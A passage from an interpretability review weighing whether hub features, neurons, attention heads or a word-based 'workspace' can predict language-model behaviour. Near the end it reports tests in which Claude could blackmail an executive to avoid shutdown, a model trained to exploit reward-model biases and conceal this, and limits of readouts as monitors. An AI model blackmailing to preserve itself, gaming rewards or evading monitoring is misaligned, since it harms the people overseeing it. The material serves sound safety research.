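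High influence is also a poor guide to which features determine the answer. Birardi and Paulo tested whether they could switch the model's answer to Austin by suppressing the features for another state and amplifying features from the Dallas graph. Using hand-picked features, about four at a time, switched the answer for 38 of the 49 other states. Using the 100 features with the most influence switched it for only six, although together they had about ten times as much influence as the hand-picked ones.

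The comparison wasn't entirely even, because labels let Birardi and Paulo try seven combinations of the hand-picked city, state and capital features and keep the best result, whereas they had to amplify all 100 unlabelled features at once. In an earlier version of the experiment, they also used labels to select among the high-influence features, and the success rate was higher, at between 63% and 82%. They consider that version unfair because it gave the influence ranking the benefit of the labels. But its results suggest that many of the influential features carried the right information, and that using it required knowing what each feature represents.

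### Hubs and features that keep recurring

A hub in one prompt's graph might be irrelevant on another prompt. A feature can also appear in nearly every graph without having much influence in any of them. To predict the model's behaviour on new inputs from a few features, one would want features that appear in many graphs and have a lot of influence in them.

Birardi and Paulo compared the features they found for different subjects of the same kind, such as two US states or two novels. For states, the overlap (features in both sets, divided by features in either) was 0.54 in early layers and 0.29 in late ones. Across all four topics (states, novels, products and paintings), the overlap was 1.4 to 3.0 times as high in early layers as in late ones. This makes sense because late layers have to prepare a specific answer. But the prompts for different states share most of their words, and early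 features often respond to individual words. Some of the overlap probably comes from this shared wording and wouldn't carry over to a question phrased differently.

Features that appeared in both graphs of a pair with the same role held between 25% and 53% of the influence, depending on the topic. In the comparison that Birardi and Paulo work through in detail, between Dallas and Oakland, these features held a large share because there were many of them, not because they were hubs. Each was on average only slightly more influential than a feature found in just one city's graph. The 119 shared features held 50.6% of the influence in the Dallas graph, or 0.43% each, while the 55 features found only in that graph held 21.7%, or 0.39% each. In the Oakland graph, the averages were 0.41% for shared features and 0.31% for features found only there.

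Splitting can also hide a recurring hub. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature that promoted "during" covered only some of the contexts, and the features became even more specific with larger transcoders.

### A complete map of one layer

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured average effects over a set of inputs rather than effects on individual inputs. The model was Geneformer, a transformer that reads the activity of genes in a single cell. Kendiukhov individually ablated each of the 4,065 SAE features that were active often enough in layer 5 and recorded, in 20 cells, the effect on features in layers 6, 11 and 17. An effect counted as an edge if it was larger than half a standard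 deviation and consistent across the data.

The map has 1,393,850 edges. The median feature has 284, the best connected has 2,138, and 72 features have more than 1,000. Kendiukhov calls the distribution heavy-tailed and "reminiscent of scale-free network architectures", and suggests that the hubs are "major computational bottlenecks".

The published numbers don't support this. Kendiukhov reports no test of a power law, the usual signature of a scale-free network, against alternatives such as a lognormal or exponential distribution. A tail usually counts as heavy if extreme values are more common than in an exponential distribution. An exponential distribution with the same mean would put about 220 of the features above 1,000 edges, three times as many as Kendiukhov found. The best-connected feature has six times the average number of edges, compared with 33 times for the best-connected airport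 in the network from the start of this report.

The edges aren't very concentrated either. The 72 largest hubs make up 1.8% of the features and have between 6% and 7% of the edges. Weighting each feature by its number of edges, the published counts imply a participation ratio of at least 1,700 out of 4,065. These hubs can hardly be bottlenecks, because most of the connections bypass them. But edge counts don't measure the strength of the effects, which might be distributed much less evenly.

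In earlier work, Kendiukhov traced only 30 features, chosen because they matched known biological functions, and found an average of 1,737 edges per feature, compared with 343 in the full map. The gap is large mainly because the earlier study looked for effects in 12 later layers instead of three, so it isn't good evidence that features with known functions are much better connected. Per layer, the averages are about 145 and 114. Even these aren't strictly comparable, because effects fade with distance. In the full map, half of the edges lead to layer 6 and only 18% to layer 17. The earlier study also used 200 cells per feature instead of 20, so chance had less effect on which weak effects passed the threshold.

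In the full map, features with a biological label are no more likely to be hubs than features without one. Eight of the 20 best-connected features (40%) have no label, which is close to the rate among all features (46%). A researcher who studies only labelled features would miss many of the hubs.

Kendiukhov also ablated three features at once, in eight combinations, most of which took all three features from a single biological pathway. In the single-pathway combinations, the combined effect averaged 59% of the sum of the separate effects. Adding up the separate effects would therefore overestimate the combined effect by about 70%. This is a problem for the argument from hubs, which assumes that contributions add up.

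### Large weights that don't matter

An attribution graph has to be rebuilt for every prompt, but a model's weights stay the same. If the important connections could be read directly from the virtual weights between features, they would also apply to new inputs. However, millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so unrelated features end up connected by accident. These accidental connections, called *interference weights*, can be large. In Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, a significant proportion of the top millionth of positive virtual weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

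*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines a one-layer transformer small enough to study in full. The model has 2.9 million parameters, which expand into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" (as in "ACETYLCHOLINE") promotes "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the model's predictions worse.

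Turner, Wu and Batson scored weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. *Helpfulness* is how much the model's loss (its prediction error) would rise without the weight, and is negative for harmful weights. Among the direct weights from "IN", the median is about a third the size of the largest, so the sizes look fairly even, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. A hub count based on raw weights could therefore miss almost all of the concentration in the weights' effects and could pick out the wrong connections.

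Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness. Helpfulness is very concentrated, but 2.4% of 331 million weights is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Even a tiny model can have far too many important connections for anyone to read. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a different choice of features would give a sparser description, and think better ways of ranking the weights would help much less.

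### When transcoders skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders may also create hubs that the original model doesn't have. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer give a path of seven successive "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merges them into features in layer 1 that write to many later layers. Ameisen and colleagues consider this mostly an advantage because it removes repetition. But they also saw signs that "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other across layers, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the graph describes the wrong mechanism.

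Merging can also cause a more serious error by hiding a step of the computation. For example, a network might have four yes-or-no inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second layer outputs "yes" if both are true. Only four of the 16 possible inputs give a "yes". A cross-layer transcoder could have one first-layer feature for each of these four inputs, with each feature writing "yes" directly into the second layer's output. It would reproduce that output perfectly with no second-layer features. The attribution graph would then show a single-step lookup table, although the real network needs two steps.

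The training objective encourages this kind of shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty depends on the length of a feature's combined output weights across all layers. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has a combined length only twice that of a feature that writes to one, whereas the lengths of four separate features would add up to four times as much. So the transcoder can incur a smaller penalty by giving one early feature many outputs than by representing later steps separately. The early feature would then look like a hub because of how the researchers trained the transcoder.

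This matters for the concentration results above because Birardi and Paulo used a cross-layer transcoder, which could exaggerate both the importance of early features and how often they recur. Researchers can check for this by building the same graph with separate transcoders for each layer, and by ablating parts of the middle layers in the original model. If ablating a step that isn't in the graph removes the answer, the graph has left out a step that the model uses.

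### Transcoder features that are really neurons

Researchers adopted transcoders because they thought individual neurons were too polysemantic to be useful nodes. Arora and colleagues (2026) question this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) summarises Arora and colleagues' result as showing that, in some settings, circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse and faithful as circuits made of learned features. "Sparse" here means the circuit needs few nodes, which doesn't tell us how evenly they share the influence.

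Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared 13 transcoders with the neurons of the models they imitate. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if what it responds to and what it writes closely match a single neuron. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for 12 of the transcoders, and about 38% for the other. On Gemma 3 4B, stricter pruning left their share about the same, so they weren't just minor nodes. Neuron features were much rarer in the early layers.

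Neuron features are also more likely to reappear when training is repeated. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting point. With about 32,000 features per transcoder, 94% of the neuron features in one had a close match in the other, compared with about 9% of the remaining features. Making the transcoders 32 times wider added thousands of matched features but far more unmatched ones, and the share of non-neuron features with a match fell to about 1%. If a hub is a neuron feature, a second team would probably find it too. Any other hub may be partly a product of one training run, even if its influence in the graph is large.

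Neurons may also describe the model's computation better than transcoder features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for what they had removed. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately. This suggests that some of what transcoders learn has little effect on the model's behaviour. The study also found preliminary evidence against cross-layer connections. In two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to layers beyond its own, the less it resembled any neuron.

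Still, neurons aren't clearly the better choice for finding hubs. Strongly active neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but neurons are harder to interpret at lower activations, where they tend to be polysemantic. Transcoders are also much better at isolating specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, compared with close to 0% for the neuron.

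## Do a few neurons, attention heads or shared representations act as hubs?

The nodes of an attribution graph depend on the transcoder, so another team that trains its own may get different nodes. Neuroscientists often use a simpler kind of graph, in which an edge connects two brain regions if their activity rises and falls together. Several groups have built this kind of graph for language models, using neurons or attention heads as nodes.

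### Hub neurons

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, draw such graphs for single neurons. By "neuron" they mean one coordinate of the residual stream, not a neuron inside an MLP block. The smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested has 896 of these per layer, and the largest has 5,120. While the model reads a text, each coordinate takes one value per token, and the edge between coordinates $i$ and $j$ is the correlation between their values:

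$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (h_{ik}-\bar h_i)(h_{jk}-\bar h_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{ik}-\bar h_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{jk}-\bar h_j)^2}}$$

where $h_{ik}$ is the value of coordinate $i$ at token $k$ and $\bar h_i$ is its average over the text. Every text gives its own graph. The graph starts out with all possible edges, so it is sparse only if the researcher drops the weak ones.

The hubs are mostly the same from text to text. Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs of two Qwen2.5 models over a large sample of web pages and picked the 50 coordinates with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every text.

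They then set 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. Accuracy fell by less than 1% when the coordinates were chosen at random, and by at least 20% when they were the most active ones. When they were the ones with the highest degree, it fell by 45.4% in the smallest of five models and by 69.8% in the largest. Removing the least connected 25% of coordinates from the 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy by only 11.73%. A small share of the coordinates in this layer clearly matters much more than the rest, and degree is a better guide to which ones matter than activation is.

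### Routing or disruption?

The models depend on their hub coordinates, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models use them for computation. That may be right, but zeroing the hubs might instead do harm only by corrupting the layer's output for everything that comes later.

The size of the damage points towards the second explanation. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored just over 51% after losing its least connected quarter, so it must have started at around 60%. Removing the hubs lowered its accuracy by 57.5%. If that is a relative drop, the model ended up at about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. If it means percentage points, the model ended up at about 5% and had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Either way, the model lost the whole ability at once, so the result doesn't show which information the hubs carried.

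Zeroing a coordinate also removes its average value, which the graph doesn't measure. The correlation formula subtracts that average, so a hub's degree depends only on how the coordinate fluctuates. If a hub coordinate varies between 49 and 51, setting it to zero removes the small variation that made it a hub, but also the constant 50, which later layers may rely on. And because each layer rescales the residual stream by its overall size before using it, deleting a few very large coordinates makes all the others larger after rescaling.

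The comparison with the most active coordinates counts somewhat against this, since those coordinates should include the largest values, and removing them did less harm. A better test would replace each hub's value with its average. If accuracy survived, the constant part of those values was what mattered. If patching in the hubs' values from another question changed the answer to match that question, that would be good evidence of routing. Zheng and colleagues tried only zeroing in this experiment.

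They did find one coordinate with a more specific effect. Fixing coordinate 894 in layer 12 of the smallest model at various values changed the outputs 3.57 times as much on science and engineering questions as on social science questions. However, they found it by searching through individual neurons, and the most lopsided result of a large search will look striking partly by chance.

### Correlated activity is not influence

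Two coordinates in the same layer can't influence each other at the same token, because the model computes them in parallel. So none of the edges in Zheng and colleagues' graphs is a causal edge of the kind an attribution graph tries to show. Two coordinates can be correlated just because both respond to the same thing, such as the start of a sentence.

Shared input can even produce hubs. Let every node's activity be a common signal with variance 1 plus its own independent noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$. No node influences any other, but the correlation between two of them is

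$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_i^2)(1+\sigma_j^2)}}.$$

If all the nodes carry a common signal with variance 1, plus independent noise, a node with less noise can look like a hub. When one node has a noise variance of 0.1 and the others have 3, the quiet node's correlation with each of the others is 0.48, while the others have correlations of 0.25 among themselves. A researcher who keeps only edges above 0.4 gets a star with the quiet node at its centre. This node is the best indicator of the common signal, which makes it useful for monitoring the network, but removing it would not affect the other nodes.

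Correlation graphs with a few dominant hubs also occur outside language models. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, found them in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

### Modularity in graphs of attention heads

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) build two graphs of the same attention heads. In the first, an edge measures how strongly the weights let a later head read what an earlier head writes. In the second, an edge is the correlation between the sizes of two heads' outputs over 50,000 tokens. They consider shared input the main source of error in the second graph and estimate that it inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude, so they subtract the part of each head's activity that the overall size of the residual stream can explain. In the toy example, this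 subtraction would remove every edge. In a real model, some shared input will remain because a single number can't capture everything that two heads both read.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads. To save memory, its designers made every four neighbouring heads share some of their weights. Correlation strength averaged 0.360 between heads that share weights and 0.176 between other heads in the same layer. A standard algorithm that searches for the division with the highest modularity also tended to put heads that share weights together, although it had no information about the sharing. On average, 79.5% of a group of four were in the same community, compared with 68.5% after random shuffling.

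This is a good check that the method detects something real. It also means that some of the modularity in a graph of heads comes from the model's design and is not evidence of what the model has learned. The communities depend on the search settings too. Li and colleagues try 16 settings for the preferred size of communities and keep the division with the highest score, but their formula gives higher scores at the settings that favour large communities.

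*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) presents two graphs of attention heads, based on how well the current activity of a pair of heads predicts what the pair will do at the next token. Edges in the first graph measure *redundant* information, which either head alone provides. Edges in the second measure *synergistic* information, which is available only from both heads together, as when the answer depends on whether two switches are in the same position. In every model examined, the redundancy graph was more modular, while the synergy graph had higher global efficiency, which means that short, strong paths connect most pairs of heads.

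The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, and removing them harms performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant heads does. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which discusses the same experiments, reports that untrained networks have no such synergistic core. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in five Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell fastest when they removed the most synergistic heads first, and slowest when they started with the most redundant ones. They also measured modularity and global efficiency, but they describe those graphs as auxiliary and base their argument on the ablations. They scored the heads using only ten mathematics questions.

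In a redundant group, one head can stand in for the rest, so an observer needs to understand only a few of them, but these are the heads whose removal matters least. Knowing only one head of a pair helps least with the heads that matter most.

The correlation, redundancy and synergy graphs record only the size of a head's output, so a head that copies "Paris" and one that copies "Rome" would look identical if their outputs were the same size. The number of edges is not always informative about the model either. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), which relates small-world structure in head graphs to performance, keeps a fixed fraction of the strongest edges, so its graphs are all equally sparse.

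### Communities of modules

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, use larger nodes, which are blocks of weights called "modules", and connect them less directly. They pruned three models to estimate how much each module contributes to performance on various datasets, then linked the datasets to the cognitive skills they require. Two modules get a strong edge if they matter for similar skills. These edges don't measure whether information passes between the modules.

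They describe each module's position by two numbers. The *participation coefficient* is

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_s \left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where $k_i$ is the total weight of module $i$'s edges and $k_{is}$ is the weight of those that lead to community $s$. A module with all its edges in one community scores 0, and one with edges spread evenly over four communities scores 0.75. (It uses the same sum of squared shares as the participation ratio, but it measures how one node's edges are spread over communities.) The other number, a z-score, compares a module's connections inside its own community with those of its neighbours there. A module that scores high on both would be a hub that also bridges communities.

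The participation coefficients varied widely, and many modules had strong links to several communities. Each community had a distinctive mix of skills, but the mixes didn't match the categories psychologists use, such as memory or language. The pattern was similar in all three models (Llama, its chat version, and Vicuna, which other researchers made by training Llama further). Because the models are closely related, they hardly count as independent confirmations.

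If the communities were functional units, training the one that matches a skill should improve that skill more than training random modules. Bhandari and colleagues found that training the matching community changed the weights most but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training the same number of random modules. Training all modules worked best. These results give weak support to the idea that skills reside in these communities, but they don't rule it out, because a model may be able to learn a skill in parts that it doesn't currently use for that skill.

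### A workspace of words

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that many specialised brain processes run separately and unconsciously, and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. The candidate hub is a set of directions in the residual stream, spread over the same coordinates as everything else in the stream.

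They start from the representations that a model is ready to put into words. Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that token and at later ones. For small changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts:

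$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into a score for every token, to produce a ranked list of words. On a single prompt, a direction might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging over prompts leaves the directions that promote the word across many contexts, now or later in the text.

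Each token in the vocabulary gets one direction, its lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough lens vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the workspace, or "J-space", as the activations that a small number of lens vectors can produce, usually no more than 25, which is roughly how many are active above chance at one time. These few vectors explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in activations than random directions would.

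The workspace operates in layers from about a third of the way through the model to shortly before the output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in these layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an equal amount of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

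But a concept also has a representation outside the workspace, and perhaps swapping that would work as well. To check, they found each concept's direction without using the lens and split it into a workspace part and a remainder. The workspace part held only about 6–7% of the variance in the first test below and 10–15% in the second:

| What the swap should change | Workspace part only | Remainder only | Remainder, with the workspace held fixed |
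|---|---|---|---|
| The item the model reports having thought of | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| The answer to a two-step question | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the last column, the researchers stopped the remainder from altering the workspace in later layers. Most of its effect disappeared, so it had mainly worked through the workspace. Influence on these tasks is highly concentrated, even though the activations themselves are not. (The share of variance in the worked example earlier in this report was a share of the output's variance, so a small share here doesn't imply poor predictions.)

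### How widely the workspace broadcasts

If a representation is a hub, many different computations should use it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. For example, they replaced the model's direction for "France" with its direction for "China" in the same way whether the prompt asked for the capital, the language or the continent, and checked whether each answer became the correct one for China. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did when they doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They mostly failed where the original concept had been only weakly present in the workspace. So one direction can supply several different computations, but we can't assume that it supplies any particular one.

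The weights provide some structural support. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplify lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, but hardly amplify the output directions of individual neurons. Some of this may be because the lens picks out directions with a large average effect on the output, and amplification can produce such an effect. The swaps are more convincing evidence because the "ant" swap had to produce a specific answer, 6.

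A few attention heads also seem to specialise in copying workspace content from one token to another, which makes them hubs for that content. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the top 1% of them, 67% of the leading words in the lens remained at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The model's ability to report a concept the researchers had inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Yet its top prediction on ordinary text changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

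### What survives without it

To switch off the workspace more thoroughly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, since removing those would have directly prevented the answer. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when they used the widest range of layers, but most predictions on ordinary text stayed the same.

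Performance was essentially unchanged on sentiment classification, judging grammar, extracting answers from a passage and the MMLU exam. It fell well below that of the intact Haiku model on translation, summarising, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, trivia questions and writing sonnets. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text. The model's descriptions of experience, its own or a fictional person's, also became more detached and mechanical.

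The experiment on hub neurons lacks this selectivity. If removing the workspace had disrupted the activations generally, it would have harmed classification and MMLU as well. MMLU scores collapsed when Zheng and colleagues removed 1% of coordinates from one layer, but they did not collapse when the workspace was removed from many layers. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but the hub neurons and the workspace are probably different things.

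Gurnee and colleagues ran even cleaner experiments on a single piece of information, the language of a Spanish passage. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, the model said the passage was in French and named Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It could also still detect a French sentence in the middle of the passage.

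The result was similar for line lengths. A model that continues text with regular line breaks has to keep track of how many characters it has written. No number appeared in the workspace while it did so, and replacing any counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not affect where the line ended. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

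Some computations depend heavily on the workspace, but others use the same information by a different route, so the workspace is not a bottleneck. It isn't a module either, and Gurnee and colleagues offer no evidence that the rest of the model divides into separate modules, as the theory supposes the brain does.

### Dehaene and Naccache's commentary

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of the workspace theory. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. They had discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, which ran new experiments in response, so the commentary is partly a collaboration.

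The workspace theory of the brain predicts dedicated workspace neurons with unusually long connections, which an anatomist could in principle find by looking at the wiring. Claude's workspace instead consists of directions that share their neurons with unrelated content, so counting each neuron's connections would not reveal it.

Dehaene and Naccache also questioned whether information enters the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as it seems to in people. Gurnee and colleagues later gave the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activations shifted gradually with the proportions of the blend, but from about the start of the workspace they jumped to one country or the other. The apparent capacity of 25 concepts also seemed too high, since people hold only three or four items in working memory. But many of the 25 were related words for one idea. When the model read a list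 of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Another of their suggestions led to a test of self-control, in which the model read a description that implied France without naming it, then had to name either France or a different country. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid the word about five times as often. So, depending on the layer, the same concept can be necessary for one task but not another.

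The lens can only show concepts that have a single token. Its poor results for number words might mean that the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens has the wrong directions for them. Gurnee and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude models, but readouts are available for some open models, so others can look for the same structure there.

### What could an observer predict?

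The full residual stream is too large for anyone to read, but a person can read a couple of dozen words per token. An observer who sees "spider" or "21" halfway through a calculation has a good idea of what comes next. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This only helps while the model is running, because someone who has only the prompt still has to work out what will enter the workspace.

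A word's presence in the workspace doesn't show that the model is using it. "Spanish" appeared about as often when the model continued the passage as when it named the language, but only naming the language depended on it. On ordinary inputs, an observer who reads "Spanish" and expects more Spanish will still be right. But the word can mislead when the workspace and the automatic route disagree. After the swap, an observer who read "French" would have predicted the wrong language for the rest of the passage.

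Taking the words in the workspace at face value can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the workspace, as if the model was about to object, but in 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option.

They also put the model in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" before the model had written a word, but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. An observer with only the readout would have seen both sets of words without knowing whether the model would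 attempt blackmail.

The lens may be better at showing that something is wrong than at predicting what the model will do. Other researchers had trained one model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. When the model answered ordinary questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?", the lens often listed "reward" and "bias", which it never did for a normal model. That would be a valuable warning, but it wouldn't reveal that the model tends to add chocolate to a banana bread recipe, one of the behaviours it had learned. The researchers also knew what they were looking for.

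It's hard to know in advance which behaviour will bypass the workspace. Choosing answers on MMLU survived the ablation but producing answers to trivia questions didn't, although both rely on recalled facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining an automatic task in a language model as one that doesn't depend on the workspace. That definition is reasonable, but it means someone has to run the ablation before calling a new task automatic. They also warn that a harmful behaviour might become automatic with enough practice, and the workspace could then look normal while the model carried it out.

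## Are the same hubs found across methods, prompts and tasks?

A hub can help predict behaviour on new inputs only if it is still a hub on those inputs. Researchers using a different method should also be able to find it, and if it supposedly explains one task, it should matter more for that task than for others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports tests of this kind on five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

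They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in the prompt, two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, a standard test in circuit research, the model is given a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Ann".

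### Measuring consistency and specificity

For each task, Li and Subramani took 1,000 prompts and paired each one with an altered prompt that has a different answer. They scored every node on each pair and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of the 1,000 prompt circuits. Consistency, or *reuse*, is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

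$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

In Gemma 2 2B, a prompt's circuit has 24 heads and MLP blocks in total, so 88% reuse means that about 21 of them belong to the task circuit.

To see whether the task circuit matters, they set its activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They did the same with a random set of nodes from outside the circuit, intended to match it in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks:

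$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average it loses when each of the other five tasks' circuits is ablated. If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is ablated and an average of 35 points when another task's circuit is ablated, the gap is 25 points.

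None of this measures how concentrated influence is or whether a bottleneck exists. The specificity gap comes closest to measuring modularity, since tasks that ran on separate modules would have large gaps.

Li and Subramani scored nodes with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and did everything twice, once with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and once with individual MLP neurons:

| Nodes and scoring method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
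|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The large nodes recur across prompts but aren't specific to a task, while the small nodes, which are task-specific, mostly don't recur.

### When the circuit is almost every MLP block

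On the EAP-IG figures, ablating another task's circuit hurts addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit does, in large part because the circuits contain most of the model's MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG ranks the MLP blocks above nearly all the heads, so a 24-node circuit consists almost entirely of MLP blocks. The published counts imply that the addition circuit contains about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, and that in Llama-3.2-3B it contains all 28 MLP blocks and a similar number of heads. A model can do very little without its MLP blocks, so ablating any of these circuits hurts addition to a similar degree.

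The random set used for comparison should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but only about two MLP blocks remain outside the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B, and none in Llama-3.2-3B. Part of the circuit's measured necessity may therefore come from MLP blocks mattering more than attention heads.

RelP picks more heads, so its circuits are a fairer test. Its specificity gap is about 13 points in the two Gemma models but between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the Llama and Qwen models, so the lack of specificity in the latter has some other cause. However, ablating RelP's circuits does only slightly more damage than ablating random nodes.

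Li and Subramani also looked for specialised nodes within the overlapping EAP-IG circuits. For each pair of tasks, they separately ablated the nodes shared by both circuits and the nodes found in only one, this time counting only nodes that appeared on every prompt. Ablating the nodes found in only one circuit mostly harmed other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive nodes removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

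Reuse can be high even when the model can't do the task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with public training checkpoints, through about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. Their stricter measure counts only nodes found in at least 95% of prompt circuits. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and most of the later fall came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. But accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions stayed near chance for most of training.

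A circuit can also become much less important late in training. With larger circuits (the top 30% of nodes), the necessity of the IOI circuit was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage. It fell to 9–13% after a short final stage on about 51 billion tokens of curated data. Findings about the circuit from before that stage would have been a poor guide to the finished model.

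### Small nodes that rarely recur

A neuron reuse of 3.9% doesn't rule out predicting behaviour from hubs, because the measure counts every node in a circuit equally. In the worked example earlier in this report, ten hubs out of 1,000 nodes accounted for 90% of the variance. Suppose each prompt's circuit in that example contained the ten hubs and 90 other nodes that changed from prompt to prompt. Reuse would be only 10%, yet someone who understood just the hubs would predict the right sign nine times out of ten.

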